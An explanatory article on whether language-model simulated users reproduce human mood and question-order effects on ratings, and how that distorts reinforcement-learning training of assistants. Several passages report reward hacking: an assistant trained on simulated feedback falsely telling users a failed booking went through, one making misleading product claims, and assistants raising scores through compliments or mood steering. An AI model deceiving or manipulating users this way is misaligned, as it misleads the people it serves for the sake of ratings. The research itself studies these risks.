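# Whether language-model simulated users reproduce human mood and context effects on ratings

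## Simulated users as raters in conversational training

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant and often rates the conversation afterwards. Developers use simulated users to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them, because human testers are slow and expensive and a single training run can take a hundred thousand conversations. A bad morning, the previous question on the form, or the order of the answer boxes can change how people rate the same thing. If these factors change simulated users' ratings in the same way, an assistant in training may learn ways to influence the ratings that may or may not work on people.

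Before language models, researchers trained dialogue systems against rule-based and statistical models of users, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Similar simulators for recommender systems required large amounts of user data and supported only one form of recommendation, according to Ni, Wang and colleagues in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (2026).

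A page of instructions can be enough to make a language model act as a user. A role-playing simulator is a general-purpose model prompted in this way, while a fine-tuned simulator has had further training on what real users wrote.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its own attempts, without showing it correct answers to copy. The assistant being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop in enough detail to follow each step.

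The simulated user starts with a short summary of what a real person once wanted from a chatbot, such as a more concise version of a text. The assistant does not see this summary and has to work out the aim from what the simulated user writes. The two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or five exchanges have passed. The whole conversation then gets one score from 0 to 10. The assistant plays the same task five times, and the conversations differ because its replies contain some randomness. The training algorithm compares the five scores and makes replies from the higher-scoring conversations more likely and those from the lower-scoring ones less likely. Each training step covers 64 tasks, or 320 conversations, and a run lasts about 300 steps.

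The simulator does not change during training. *MIMESIS* (2026), a recent system with the same design, freezes the simulator before training the assistant and excludes the simulated user's words from the training objective, though they still serve as context for the next reply. The assistant is therefore trained to write replies that lead to high-scoring conversations, not to write user turns.

This procedure reinforces replies according to their scores alone, so a reply that merely pleased the simulated user is reinforced as much as one that solved the problem if both earn the same score. An exploit is a tactic that raises the rating without improving what the rating should measure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, for example, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant a booking tool that always failed. Simulated users tended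 to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and during training the assistant began to tell them that the booking had gone through.

### Where the score comes from

The word "reward" covers three different things in this literature, and a simulated user's mood reaches each of them by a different route.

A simulated user can give a rating in character. Williams and colleagues prompted a model to take the user's perspective and rate the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Instead of using the number the model wrote, they averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a model evenly split between 7 and 8 yields 7.5. A simulated user can also make a choice in character. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model play a customer who has consulted the chatbots of two online stores, and asked it which store's service was more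 satisfactory. They call this model a simulated judge, although the prompt addresses it as the customer.

The second is an emotion score that the simulator updates during the conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, the simulator works out how the reply would make such a person feel, adjusts a score between 0 and 100, and writes its next turn based on the new score. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. Because the simulated user's feeling is itself the target, and not a rating of something else that feelings could contaminate, the main concern is whether that feeling changes as a person's would.

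The third source is an LLM judge, a language model that scores the conversation without playing the user. Suh and colleagues used two judges and averaged their scores. The judges see the summary of what the user wanted and the full conversation, and they score helpfulness using a rubric that covers fit with the user's aim, usefulness and clarity. A simulated user's good mood can still affect the score, but only through the text. For example, a delighted last message may lead a judge to rate the earlier turns more highly. A judge's scores may also be sensitive to flattery or length, independently of the simulator.

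Evidence about one of these sources may not hold for another. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that writing the user's turns and evaluating the assistant are separate roles, and that a simulator can resemble people in one but not the other.

### The effects, and a way to compare them

Psychologists and survey researchers have names for several ways in which a rating can shift while the thing rated stays the same.

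A mood effect is a change in a rating caused by a feeling unrelated to the thing being rated. For example, a diner who finds a parking ticket on their windscreen might give the restaurant three stars instead of four.

Priming occurs when something a person has just encountered influences their judgment, whether or not any feeling is involved. For example, a diner who has just read about a food poisoning outbreak notices a smear on a glass and rates the restaurant lower for hygiene than they otherwise would.

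A question-order effect is a change in an answer caused by which question came before it. For example, a hotel guest who is asked about noise just before rating the whole stay may remember a noisy lift and give the stay a lower rating. This is called assimilation, because the later answer moves towards the earlier one. The later answer can also move away from the earlier one, which is called contrast. A guest who has just given breakfast full marks may rate the room lower because it seems drab by comparison.

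A response-order effect comes from the order of the answer options on a form. A patient in a hurry ticks the first option that seems acceptable, which is "good" when the list starts with "excellent" and "fair" when it starts with "poor".

To compare a simulator with people, an experimenter applies the same manipulation to both and divides one shift by the other:

effect ratio = simulator's effect ÷ human effect

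Suppose an irritating wait lowers people's ratings by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. If a simulator's ratings also fall by 0.4, the ratio of its change to the human change is 1, and the simulator is faithful. If they fall by 1.2, the ratio is 3 and the simulator overstates the effect. If they fall by 0.1, the ratio is 0.25 and it understates the effect. If they rise by 0.2, the ratio is −0.5 and the effect is reversed.

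The ratio of the simulator's effect to the human effect becomes useless when the human effect is close to zero. If a manipulation moves people's ratings by 0.02 points and the simulator's by 0.3, the ratio is 15. With a slightly different sample of people, whose ratings moved by −0.02, it would be −15, even though the simulator hadn't changed. In such cases the difference between the two effects is the number to report, because it barely changes, from 0.28 with the first sample to 0.32 with the second. These cases are not rare, since a context effect that seems plausible can turn out to be tiny in an experiment.

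### Why a constant error does little harm

The most visible fault of simulated raters is that they rate too generously. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated an assistant's overall performance higher than human users did, by 18% of the rating scale. A simulator has a level bias if it is too generous or too harsh by the same amount whatever the assistant does. This bias is a serious defect for measuring how good an assistant is, but for training it matters much less than sensitivity, which is how much the rating changes when the assistant behaves differently.

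An invented example shows why. An assistant has four conversations about the same task. It fully solves the problem in two of them and half solves it in the other two, and it also compliments the user in one conversation of each pair. Suppose people would add two points for a full solution and one point for compliments. In the table below, the figure in brackets is the distance from the average of the four.

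| Conversation | People | Simulator two points too generous | Simulator three times as sensitive to compliments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, plain | 6 (+0.5) | 8 (+0.5) | 6 (−0.5) |
| Solved, compliments | 7 (+1.5) | 9 (+1.5) | 9 (+2.5) |
| Half solved, plain | 4 (−1.5) | 6 (−1.5) | 4 (−2.5) |
| Half solved, compliments | 5 (−0.5) | 7 (−0.5) | 7 (+0.5) |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Like *MIMESIS*, Suh and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works from the distances in brackets. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each conversation's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. This gives the conversation's advantage. Training makes the replies more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula in a general form that accepts any numerical score. The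 generous simulator adds two points to every score and therefore to the mean, so the subtraction removes them and its bracketed figures match the human ones exactly.

With the oversensitive simulator, two signs flip, so training discourages the plain, complete solution and encourages the half solution with compliments. Yet this simulator's average rating is closer to the human average than the generous simulator's, so choosing between them by average rating would select the wrong one.

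Dividing by the standard deviation also removes from the advantages any exaggeration that applies equally to every difference, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out this division, so a uniform exaggeration produces larger updates in the same direction. With either method, the distortion comes from changes in the weight of one thing relative to another. In the example, a compliment is worth half as much as a full solution to people, but one and a half times as much to the oversensitive simulator. An effect ratio of 3 for mood would be fairly harmless in a simulator that also tripled its response to good work.

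A simulated user's initial mood cancels out in the same way as generosity, provided that all conversations in the group share it. If an irritable user lowers every score by a point, the group mean also drops by a point, and the advantages stay the same. Suh and colleagues designed their training with this in mind. One of their simulators draws on a pool of personas, including an impatient user, and they gave all five conversations in a group the same persona. Otherwise, a conversation with the impatient user would have scored lower than an equally good one with an easier user, and the advantage would have reflected which persona was drawn.

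Whether a simulated user's mood affects training depends on how the method compares ratings. Williams and colleagues sampled one conversation per starting situation, ranked the conversations by rating, and treated the top sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Generosity shared by all users doesn't affect this ranking, but an individual user's mood does, because the ranking compares ratings from cheerful users with ratings from gloomy ones. Even within a GRPO group, the effect of mood cancels exactly only if it shifts all scores equally. An irritable user who marks down long answers more than short ones changes the differences between scores as well as their mean.

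The subtraction leaves the differences between conversations in the same group, including differences in the mood and context the assistant creates. For example, the assistant may compliment the user in one conversation but not in another, end on a cheerful line, or get the user to recall what went well just before the rating. The algorithm treats the resulting differences in score like any others, so if these behaviors raise the score, the assistant will do them more often.

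Level bias does become harmful at the end of the scale. If the generous simulator rates four points too high on a scale that stops at 10, the conversations in the table score 10, 10, 8 and 9, and the two complete solutions are tied. At six points too high, all four score 10, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL*, so the assistant learns nothing from the group. Adding artificial failures to such a group does not restore the lost information. The derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that each of the original top-scoring samples then gets the same positive advantage, which still doesn't distinguish better samples from worse ones. Such ties are most likely at the top of the scale, but a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer, a condition known as saturation,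 can also tie a whole group at 7.

### Two questions

For mood and context effects, the safety of training on simulated users depends on two questions. The first is whether simulated users reproduce the direction and size of the human effects. The second is whether the exploits that an assistant learns from simulated ratings also raise the ratings people give.

An answer to the first gives a forecast for the second. A simulator with a ratio well above 1 should teach the assistant tactics that work less well on people than in training. A ratio near zero gives the assistant no reason to learn the tactic, and a negative ratio may teach it to avoid things that people like. Even a ratio of exactly 1 offers no protection, because people in the table also give higher ratings for compliments, and a perfect copy of a gullible rater would train an assistant to use tactics that work on gullible people.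 These forecasts may be wrong, because training can reinforce a tactic only after the assistant happens to try it, and gains with a simulator can fail to appear with people for other reasons, as Suh and colleagues found when they varied the simulator.

The study by Liang and colleagues comes nearest to testing both. They first compared their simulated customer with people on ten pairs of shopping conversations, with thirty participants to a pair, and it chose the same store as the human majority every time. The simulator therefore agreed well with people on which service was better, but it may not react to a friendly tone as strongly as they do. They then tested their trained assistants on 200 people. Participants who used the assistant trained on immediate verdicts rated it 3.74 out of 5 on the spot, but 2.65 after learning whether the product met their requirements. On the study's measure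 of benefit, they did slightly worse on average than if they had bought nothing (−0.16, where no purchase counts as zero). A more truthful assistant, trained on verdicts given after a simulated outcome, got 3.69 on the spot, so people did not mark the misleading assistant down until they saw the result.

The exploit in that experiment was making false claims about products. No published study appears to have done the same for mood or question context. Such a study would apply one manipulation to both people and simulators, train an assistant on the simulated ratings, and test the assistant's tactics on people.

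## How mood and question context move human ratings

A reliable effect ratio requires an accurate estimate of the human effect. For mood and question context, those estimates have shrunk a great deal since psychologists first published them in the 1980s.

Most of the experiments asked people to rate their own lives, usually by giving a number for how happy or satisfied they were overall. Few people have such a number ready. *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999) draws the strongest conclusion from this, that the ratings do not reflect a stable inner state. It argues that people form them on the spot from whatever information comes to mind, so context has pronounced effects. Someone rating a chat with an assistant also has to form a judgment on the spot, though about something much smaller than a life. The same effects may apply to chat ratings, but this is an assumption.

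### Sunny days and rainy days

In the experiment that made the mood effect famous, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois, pretended to be calling from out of town and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The interviewer made some calls on the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey spell, and others several days into a new stretch of rain. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recalled twenty years later that students were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking how the weather was, which raised ratings on rainy days but did not change them on sunny days.

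The original article, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), reports on interviews with 84 people. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports that when the interviewer didn't mention the weather in an aside, well-being ratings differed by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale between sunny and rainy days.

Schwarz and Clore explained the result with a theory known as mood-as-information. People evaluating something implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and take their current feelings as the answer, unless they have a reason to discount them. For example, a student who notices that the rain is getting them down stops treating their gloom as evidence about their life.

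The rival explanation at the time was that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, and people then judge their lives by those memories. Unlike the other explanation, this one implies that the interviewer's aside should not change mood's effect on ratings, because knowing why one is gloomy doesn't change which memories come to mind.

A laboratory experiment with 61 undergraduates tested this under conditions that favored the memory account. The students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, supposedly for a study of memory for piano notes. The experimenters told some that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told a third group nothing. During a 25-minute wait, each student described a happy or sad event from their life in detail and then rated their life satisfaction. Every student in the sad condition had a sad memory in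 mind, but it had little influence on the ratings of those who could blame the room for how they felt.

Checking whether the aside about the weather restores a simulator's ratings may be a better test than measuring the size of the rainy-day drop. A language model might give lower ratings simply because gloomy words appeared earlier in its prompt. If so, mentioning the rain should not restore its ratings, and might lower them further by adding another gloomy word.

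Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from emotions. People are angry about something in particular, so they are less likely to mistake their anger for a reaction to something else. A mood usually has no obvious source, so people can more easily mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into general irritation. On this account, a customer who is furious with their landlord is less likely to mark down a chatbot than one who is irritable for no clear reason.

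### The question before

Two American surveys from the same period found opposite effects of asking about marriage before general happiness. In one, which showed assimilation, people rated their general happiness higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. In the other, which showed contrast, 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy" with life when asked about life first, but only 38.1% did so after a question about their marriage, even though well over 60% said their marriages were very happy.

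In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) explained both with two principles. First, a question brings its subject to mind, and people tend to draw on what is in mind when they answer the next question. Second, according to the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of conversation, cooperative speakers try to be informative and do not repeat what the listener already knows. A man asked "And how is your family?" right after "How is your wife?" will take "family" to mean the children, whereas after a question about his work he would include his wife. Similarly, respondents who see two survey questions as belonging together leave the first subject out when they answer the second.

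*Priming and communication* (1988) reports two experiments by Strack and colleagues, each with 180 students. In the first, Illinois students received one of three versions of a questionnaire. One version asked how happy they were with life in general and then with dating. Another put the dating question at the bottom of one page and the general question at the top of the next. The third kept that order but introduced the two questions together, as two areas of life that may matter for wellbeing. The second experiment asked how many dates students went on per month, so that nobody could simply tick the same number twice. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991), Schwarz, Strack and Mai then varied the arrangement with questions about marriage.

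The table gives the correlation between the specific answer and the general one. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Specific question | General question first | Specific question first | Specific first, both announced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Dates per month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Satisfaction with marriage | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

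Taken at face value, the middle column means that students' love lives barely mattered to their happiness until they answered a question about them. The last column fits the conversational explanation, because the same question order has much less effect when an introduction ties the questions together. Strack and colleagues inferred afterwards that respondents in the survey with the contrast result also saw the marriage and life questions as a pair.

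In their third experiment, 40 students in Mannheim rated how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. Normally the two answers had a correlation of 0.91, but this fell to 0.59 when an introduction presented them as two aspects of wellbeing. The students apparently looked for a difference between happiness and satisfaction because the form implied one. Feedback forms that list "helpfulness" and "satisfaction" under one heading may have a similar effect.

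In all three experiments, the average ratings stayed about the same. Thinking about dating presumably raised the ratings of students whose love lives were going well and lowered those of the others, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Comparing only the average ratings of people and simulators would therefore miss the effect. The effect also cannot appear in a saturated simulator, such as one in which all sixty simulated students rate their lives 8, because a correlation requires answers that vary.

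An effect that doesn't change the average rating in a survey can still help an assistant in training get higher ratings. The survey asks everyone about dating, whether it is going well or badly, but an assistant can bring up only what went well.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

Researchers often express such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Simonsohn puts the standard deviation in the weather study at about 1.69, so the gap of 1.7 points is a d of about 1, which is typical of the early literature. In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2018) reports d values of 1 to 2.5 for the effect of mood inductions on life satisfaction, from studies averaging 11 people per group.

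Both figures are reasons for doubt. With two groups of 11, a difference must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant on the usual test. If the real effect is much smaller, a study of this size can detect it only when chance inflates it, and journals at the time rarely published null results.

Lucas also argues that if a sad film or a rainy day changes life satisfaction only through mood, its effect on life satisfaction should be smaller than its effect on mood. For example, if a film lowers mood by one standard deviation, that drop might lower life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. Yet the early studies reported effects on life satisfaction at least as large as the effects mood inductions usually have on mood. The same check works for simulators. If a manipulation changes a simulated user's life rating more than its reported mood, something other than mood is probably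 changing the rating.

Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine new tests with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no significant effect. Lucas, who took part in the project, puts the pooled estimate at a d of around 0.15, less than a tenth of the original average. On the scale from the weather study, that would be about a quarter of a point. He also cites Eid and Diener (2004), who repeatedly asked the same people about their mood and life satisfaction over three months. Mood varied considerably, with little corresponding change in life satisfaction.

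The weather effect has held up less well. Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined almost a million Americans and found no sign that the weather on the day of the interview influenced life satisfaction. Simonsohn adds that unseasonable days had no larger effect. Some other large datasets show a small effect. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, followed the same people over time and found robust evidence that day-to-day weather matters, but Simonsohn calls the effect in their 90,000 Australian observations "basically zero". Both can be right, because a sample that large can establish an effect too small to be important. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports that people in a very large Chinese dataset were only slightly more satisfied on sunnier days.

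Simonsohn attributes the 1983 effect to the rainy days, when students were unusually dissatisfied, and says those days closely resembled the ones before them. This is his reply to the possible defense that the first sunny day of spring is unlike an ordinary sunny day. The 1.7-point effect of rain is also hard to believe because it is larger than the gap he cites, about 1.5 points on the same scale, between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

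Schwarz raised a better objection. He told Simonsohn by email that the study was about mistaking the source of a mood, and that the weather replications did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the failure of those replications does not refute the theory. The nine tests by Yap and colleagues are more direct evidence because they examined mood itself, and they do not rule out a weak effect.

Question order has a similar history. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) failed to reproduce the large differences in correlation, and their meta-analysis found only small differences in most studies. They argued that small effects should be expected because people who care about their health or relationships already have them in mind when they rate their lives, so asking about them first adds little. A question about public transport brings a new subject to mind, but most people will not think it relevant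 to the rating.

In Gallup's American survey data, asking about politics first moderately lowered people's ratings of their lives. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. The samples are large and use random assignment, so this effect is much harder to dismiss than the effect of asking about dating.

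In 2009 Gallup added a question that turned respondents' attention back to their own lives before they rated them. According to the *World Happiness Report 2013*, this removed more than 80% of the effect. A simulator that reproduces the drop in ratings should also reproduce the recovery, and experimenters can test both by adding one line to the questionnaire.

Evidence is mixed on whether the rest of the interview affects ratings. In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, Lucas, Freedman and Cornman compared ratings from the beginning and end of one interview and found that the questions in between had only small effects. But in a phone survey in Myanmar, described in the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How happy are you?*, respondents were 7 percentage points more likely to report being happy when the happiness questions came at the end of the survey instead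 of the beginning.

People's ratings can vary even when context effects are small. In the study by Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, the two ratings from the same hour correlated at only 0.62. Both agreed equally well with the person's ratings from earlier years, which suggests that most of the change was noise rather than an effect of the interview. A simulated user that gives exactly the same rating twice is therefore more consistent than a person, and one whose ratings change with every preceding question may be responding to context when a person's ratings would vary mostly because of noise.

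Priming experiments outside wellbeing research have a mixed record as well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) retested 13 published effects with more than 6,000 people. Two priming effects, from seeing the American flag and from seeing money, were close to zero. Anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, was larger than in the original studies. Some question-order effects in opinion polls, such as one about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, have also been found in far larger samples than the dating study's.

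### Two benchmarks

A simulator's mood effect can therefore be compared with both the human effect as first published and the current estimate of it. Suppose a simulated user's life rating falls by 0.6 standard deviations after a sad event. The simulator seems not sensitive enough if the fall is compared with a published effect of 1.5, since it is only 0.4 times as large, but it is far too sensitive by the current estimate of 0.15, which the fall exceeds by a factor of 4. A simulator that matched the published effect exactly would show 10 times the currently estimated effect.

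This is a realistic worry because language models learn from text that often repeats the early results. In 2015 the weather study was among the twenty most cited articles in its journal, and its authors' later account of how they ran it had more than 450 citations, by Simonsohn's count. Teaching material still presents the dating study as settled. In one exercise on the learning site 1Cademy, students put in order the mental steps that produce the correlation of 0.66. The replications are in the training text too, but probably in smaller numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect a model playing a user to draw on them.

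A model could learn the same exaggeration without being trained on any psychology research. After the 1983 interviews, Schwarz and Clore asked their interviewers what they had noticed, and all of them said that people are "obviously" happier on sunny days. The same belief is common in novels, diaries and small talk. A model asked to play someone on a rainy day may therefore reproduce the effect people believe rain has, which is a good deal stronger than its actual effect on their ratings.

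The current estimate is the one to use for predicting whether an assistant's tactics will work on people. The published figure is still useful as a diagnostic, because a simulator that comes close to 0.16, 0.55 and 0.26 on the three dating questionnaires may be reproducing the study's results from its training data. Experimenters can test separately whether the simulator can identify the experiment.

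The safest benchmark is a new group of people who answer the same form as the simulator, but detecting small effects requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a mood effect of 0.15 standard deviations, an experimenter needs about 700 people in each of two groups, about fifty times as many as Schwarz and Clore had in each condition of the weather study.

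## Order effects: reversed answer options and swapped questions

Reversing the answer options on a form, or swapping two of its questions, changes neither the wording nor the thing being rated. Any shift in the answers is therefore an effect of context alone, which makes these manipulations a cleaner test of simulated users than a mood cue such as rainy weather. They are also easy to run. Researchers have done so on language models hundreds of thousands of times but have seldom given people the same form.

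### Reversed answer options

People tend to favor options near the top of a list when they read it, and options at the end, which are freshest in memory, when they hear it read aloud. Reversing the list typically changes an option's share by only a few percentage points.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, expected language models to behave like readers. They tested nine models, ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes to politics, religion and family. They changed the questions in ten ways, including misspelling words, paraphrasing and reversing the list of options. They ran 167,400 interviews in total, 300 for each question with each model.

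All nine models favored the last option. When the answer list was reversed, the option that had been first moved to the bottom, and models chose it more often. The increase was 5% in the least affected model and more than 2,000% in Llama-3.1-8B.

These increases are relative, so they are hard to compare with the human figure. A 5% increase would take an option from 40% of interviews to 42%, which is about the effect that reversing a list has on people. A 2,000% increase means the model chose the option 21 times as often, which is possible only if it chose that option in fewer than 5% of interviews when it came first. The option's share may have risen from 2% to 42%, or only from 0.1% to 2.1%.

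An expanded version of the study, published in 2026, covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews. Kang notes in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) that the expanded study found the same preference in almost all the models.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models to people in oral surveys, but a person rating a chat usually reads the options on a screen. If readers favor options at the top of the list and models favor those at the bottom, the effect ratio for response order is negative on an ordinary rating form. The models in the 2025 version answered without a persona, so a simulated user told to be an impatient office worker may behave differently.

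In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, the earlier benchmark for comparing models with people, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote 2,578 pairs of questions, 271 of them on response order. They checked whether nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation shifted in the direction that survey experiments had found in people. The models generally did not, particularly those trained on human feedback, and they also reacted to misspellings that make no significant difference to people. The study compared only the direction of the shifts, so a model that shifted ten times too far would have passed. Later experiments are larger, cover newer models, and have found a shared preference for the last option. But Rupprecht and colleagues did not measure the human effect on their questions either, so nobody can yet calculate an effect ratio from this work.

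The same study found that nearly all models gave less stable answers on a ten-point scale, which simulated users often use, than on a four-point one. With eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one more often than any other. Telling the models that their answers were very important to the interviewer's research had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B refused more questions, while the larger models refused slightly less often or about as often.

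A preference for the last option may do limited harm in training, because the form normally lists the options in the same order for every conversation. But the preference shifts some scores more than others. Suppose a simulated user answers "satisfied" or "not satisfied", the score is the probability of "satisfied", and three conversations should score 50%, 80% and 95%. If "satisfied" is listed last and being last multiplies an option's odds by 7, the scores become about 88%, 97% and 99%.

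| Order of the options | Weak conversation | Good conversation | Excellent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| "Satisfied" last | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| "Satisfied" first | 13% | 36% | 73% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the gaps between conversations differ. With "satisfied" last, the excellent conversation beats the good one by less than 3 points, so the assistant learns to avoid weak conversations but gets little reward for improving good ones. With "satisfied" first, the larger gap is between the excellent and good conversations. A developer who asks in both orders can remove this distortion by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. For the good conversation, the odds are 28 and 4/7, which gives combined odds of 4, or a probability of 80%.

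### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents got the question about Clinton first, and the other half got the question about Gore first. Kang gives the share who said yes:

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 60% | 68% |

Clinton scored 7 points higher when the question about him came after the one about Gore, and Gore scored 8 points lower when his came after Clinton's. Both changes are assimilation, because each man's score moved toward the other's. The gap between them was 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

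In the same poll, the share of respondents who trusted one man but not the other was almost the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225), even though the ratings of both men had moved. The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer had predicted this pattern, called the QQ (quantum question) equality. Their model borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement but doesn't require any quantum physics in the brain. Measuring a particle changes its state, much as answering one question changes a person's frame of mind for the next.

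In words, the equality holds when the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders. In symbols, for questions A and B:

q = [p_AB(A yes, B no) + p_AB(A no, B yes)] − [p_BA(A yes, B no) + p_BA(A no, B yes)] = 0

Here p_AB is the share of people who give that pair of answers when A comes first, and p_BA is the share when B comes first. In the Clinton–Gore poll, q differs from zero by 0.004.

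An order effect can change both politicians' ratings without changing the share of people who trust one and distrust the other. Suppose order affects only 8 of 100 people, who distrust both politicians when Clinton comes first and trust both when Gore comes first. Each man's rating is 8 points higher when Gore comes first, but the number of split verdicts stays the same. The poll's figures look much like this. Wang, Busemeyer and two co-authors later found that the share of split verdicts was nearly the same in both orders across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

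The equality has no adjustable parameters and applies to any two yes/no questions, so it makes an attractive test for simulators. Kang proves, however, that a very crude respondent would pass. Suppose the respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if nothing had come before it. Let u and v be the chances of a yes to A and to B when each comes first. Then:

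chance of a split verdict = (1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

Swapping u and v leaves the chance the same in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. The crude respondent still shows an order effect, because the answer to B shifts by r × (u − v) when B comes second.

With r at 0.4, this rule takes Gore from 68% to 61% and Clinton from 50% to 57%, very close to the poll. But it predicts that 30% of people trust only one of the two men in either order, when the true figure was 22%. The rule ignores that people who trust one are more likely to trust the other anyway. It also predicts the largest order effects where the two first-position ratings are furthest apart. Across the human datasets, Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). A simulator that merely copies its last answer could satisfy the QQ equality, since the rule predicts the same share of split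 answers in both orders. Checking whether its shifts grow with the gap between the ratings would detect the copying.

### When a model gives only one answer

Kang's own experiment was a pilot on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (four billion parameters). It used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, and three repeated historical pairs with different names. The other five were new, including a pair on whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

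Kang treated the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers as shares of a population, which a pollster would need many respondents to estimate. The procedure first asks question A and records both probabilities. It then asks question B in two separate conversations, one where the model has answered yes to A and one where it has answered no, and weights each result by the probability of that first answer. For example, if the model answers yes to A with probability 0.7, and then yes to B with probability 0.9, the pair "yes, yes" has probability 0.63. Repeating the procedure with B first gives the other half of the formula.

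For all 18 pairs, Kang simply asked the model for judgments. For the eight pairs with a known survey year, Kang also ran a version with instructions to answer as an average adult American respondent of that year. This second version is a simple role-playing simulator.

Kang counted a pair as saturated if the model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer at more than half of the points measured. By that rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated under the plain instructions and 7 of the 8 under the persona. A software fault probably didn't cause this, because the pilot passed every technical check Kang had set in advance, including a comparison of the probabilities with answers the model generated.

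Saturation prevents a useful comparison with people. When 57% of respondents call Clinton honest instead of 50%, a minority have changed their answer and the rest have answered as they would have anyway. A saturated model either keeps its answer or flips it, so its order effect is about 0 or about 100 points, neither of which is close to the human effect of 7 points.

One of the historical pairs is almost certainly the Clinton–Gore poll, because it dates from 1997 and its renamed twin asks about the honesty of Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. If so, being asked about second lowered the model's approval of Clinton by 28 points and raised its approval of Gore by 46. The human changes were +7 and −8, so the ratios of model to human effect are −4 and about −6. The model's changes were therefore much larger than the human ones and in the opposite direction. When Blair and Brown replaced Clinton and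 Gore in the same positions, both signs reversed.

None of these ratios is very reliable, because changing the labels could alter the results just as drastically. In 13 of the question pairs, the model had to answer with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping the meanings of the letters. For the Clinton–Gore pair, q was −0.56 with one arrangement and +0.92 with the other. In 8 of the 13 pairs, the swap changed either q or the total size of the order effects by more than 0.3. In 4 pairs, the equality held with one arrangement but not the other. The shifts of 28 and 46 points are averages over the two arrangements. They look like moderate movement in a population, but they partly result from averaging a nearly certain yes with a nearly certain no.

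In the full set, 13 pairs violated the equality and 5 satisfied it to within 0.02 of q = 0. The 5 that satisfied it are not evidence of human-like judgment either. In one of them, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. When Kang swapped the questions, it answered no to both with certainty. The equality held because the model always gave both questions the same answer, even though approval fell by 39 points. Overall, the persona didn't help. For one pair, it moved q from −0.01 to −1.00, so the two answers almost always agreed in one order and almost always differed in the other.

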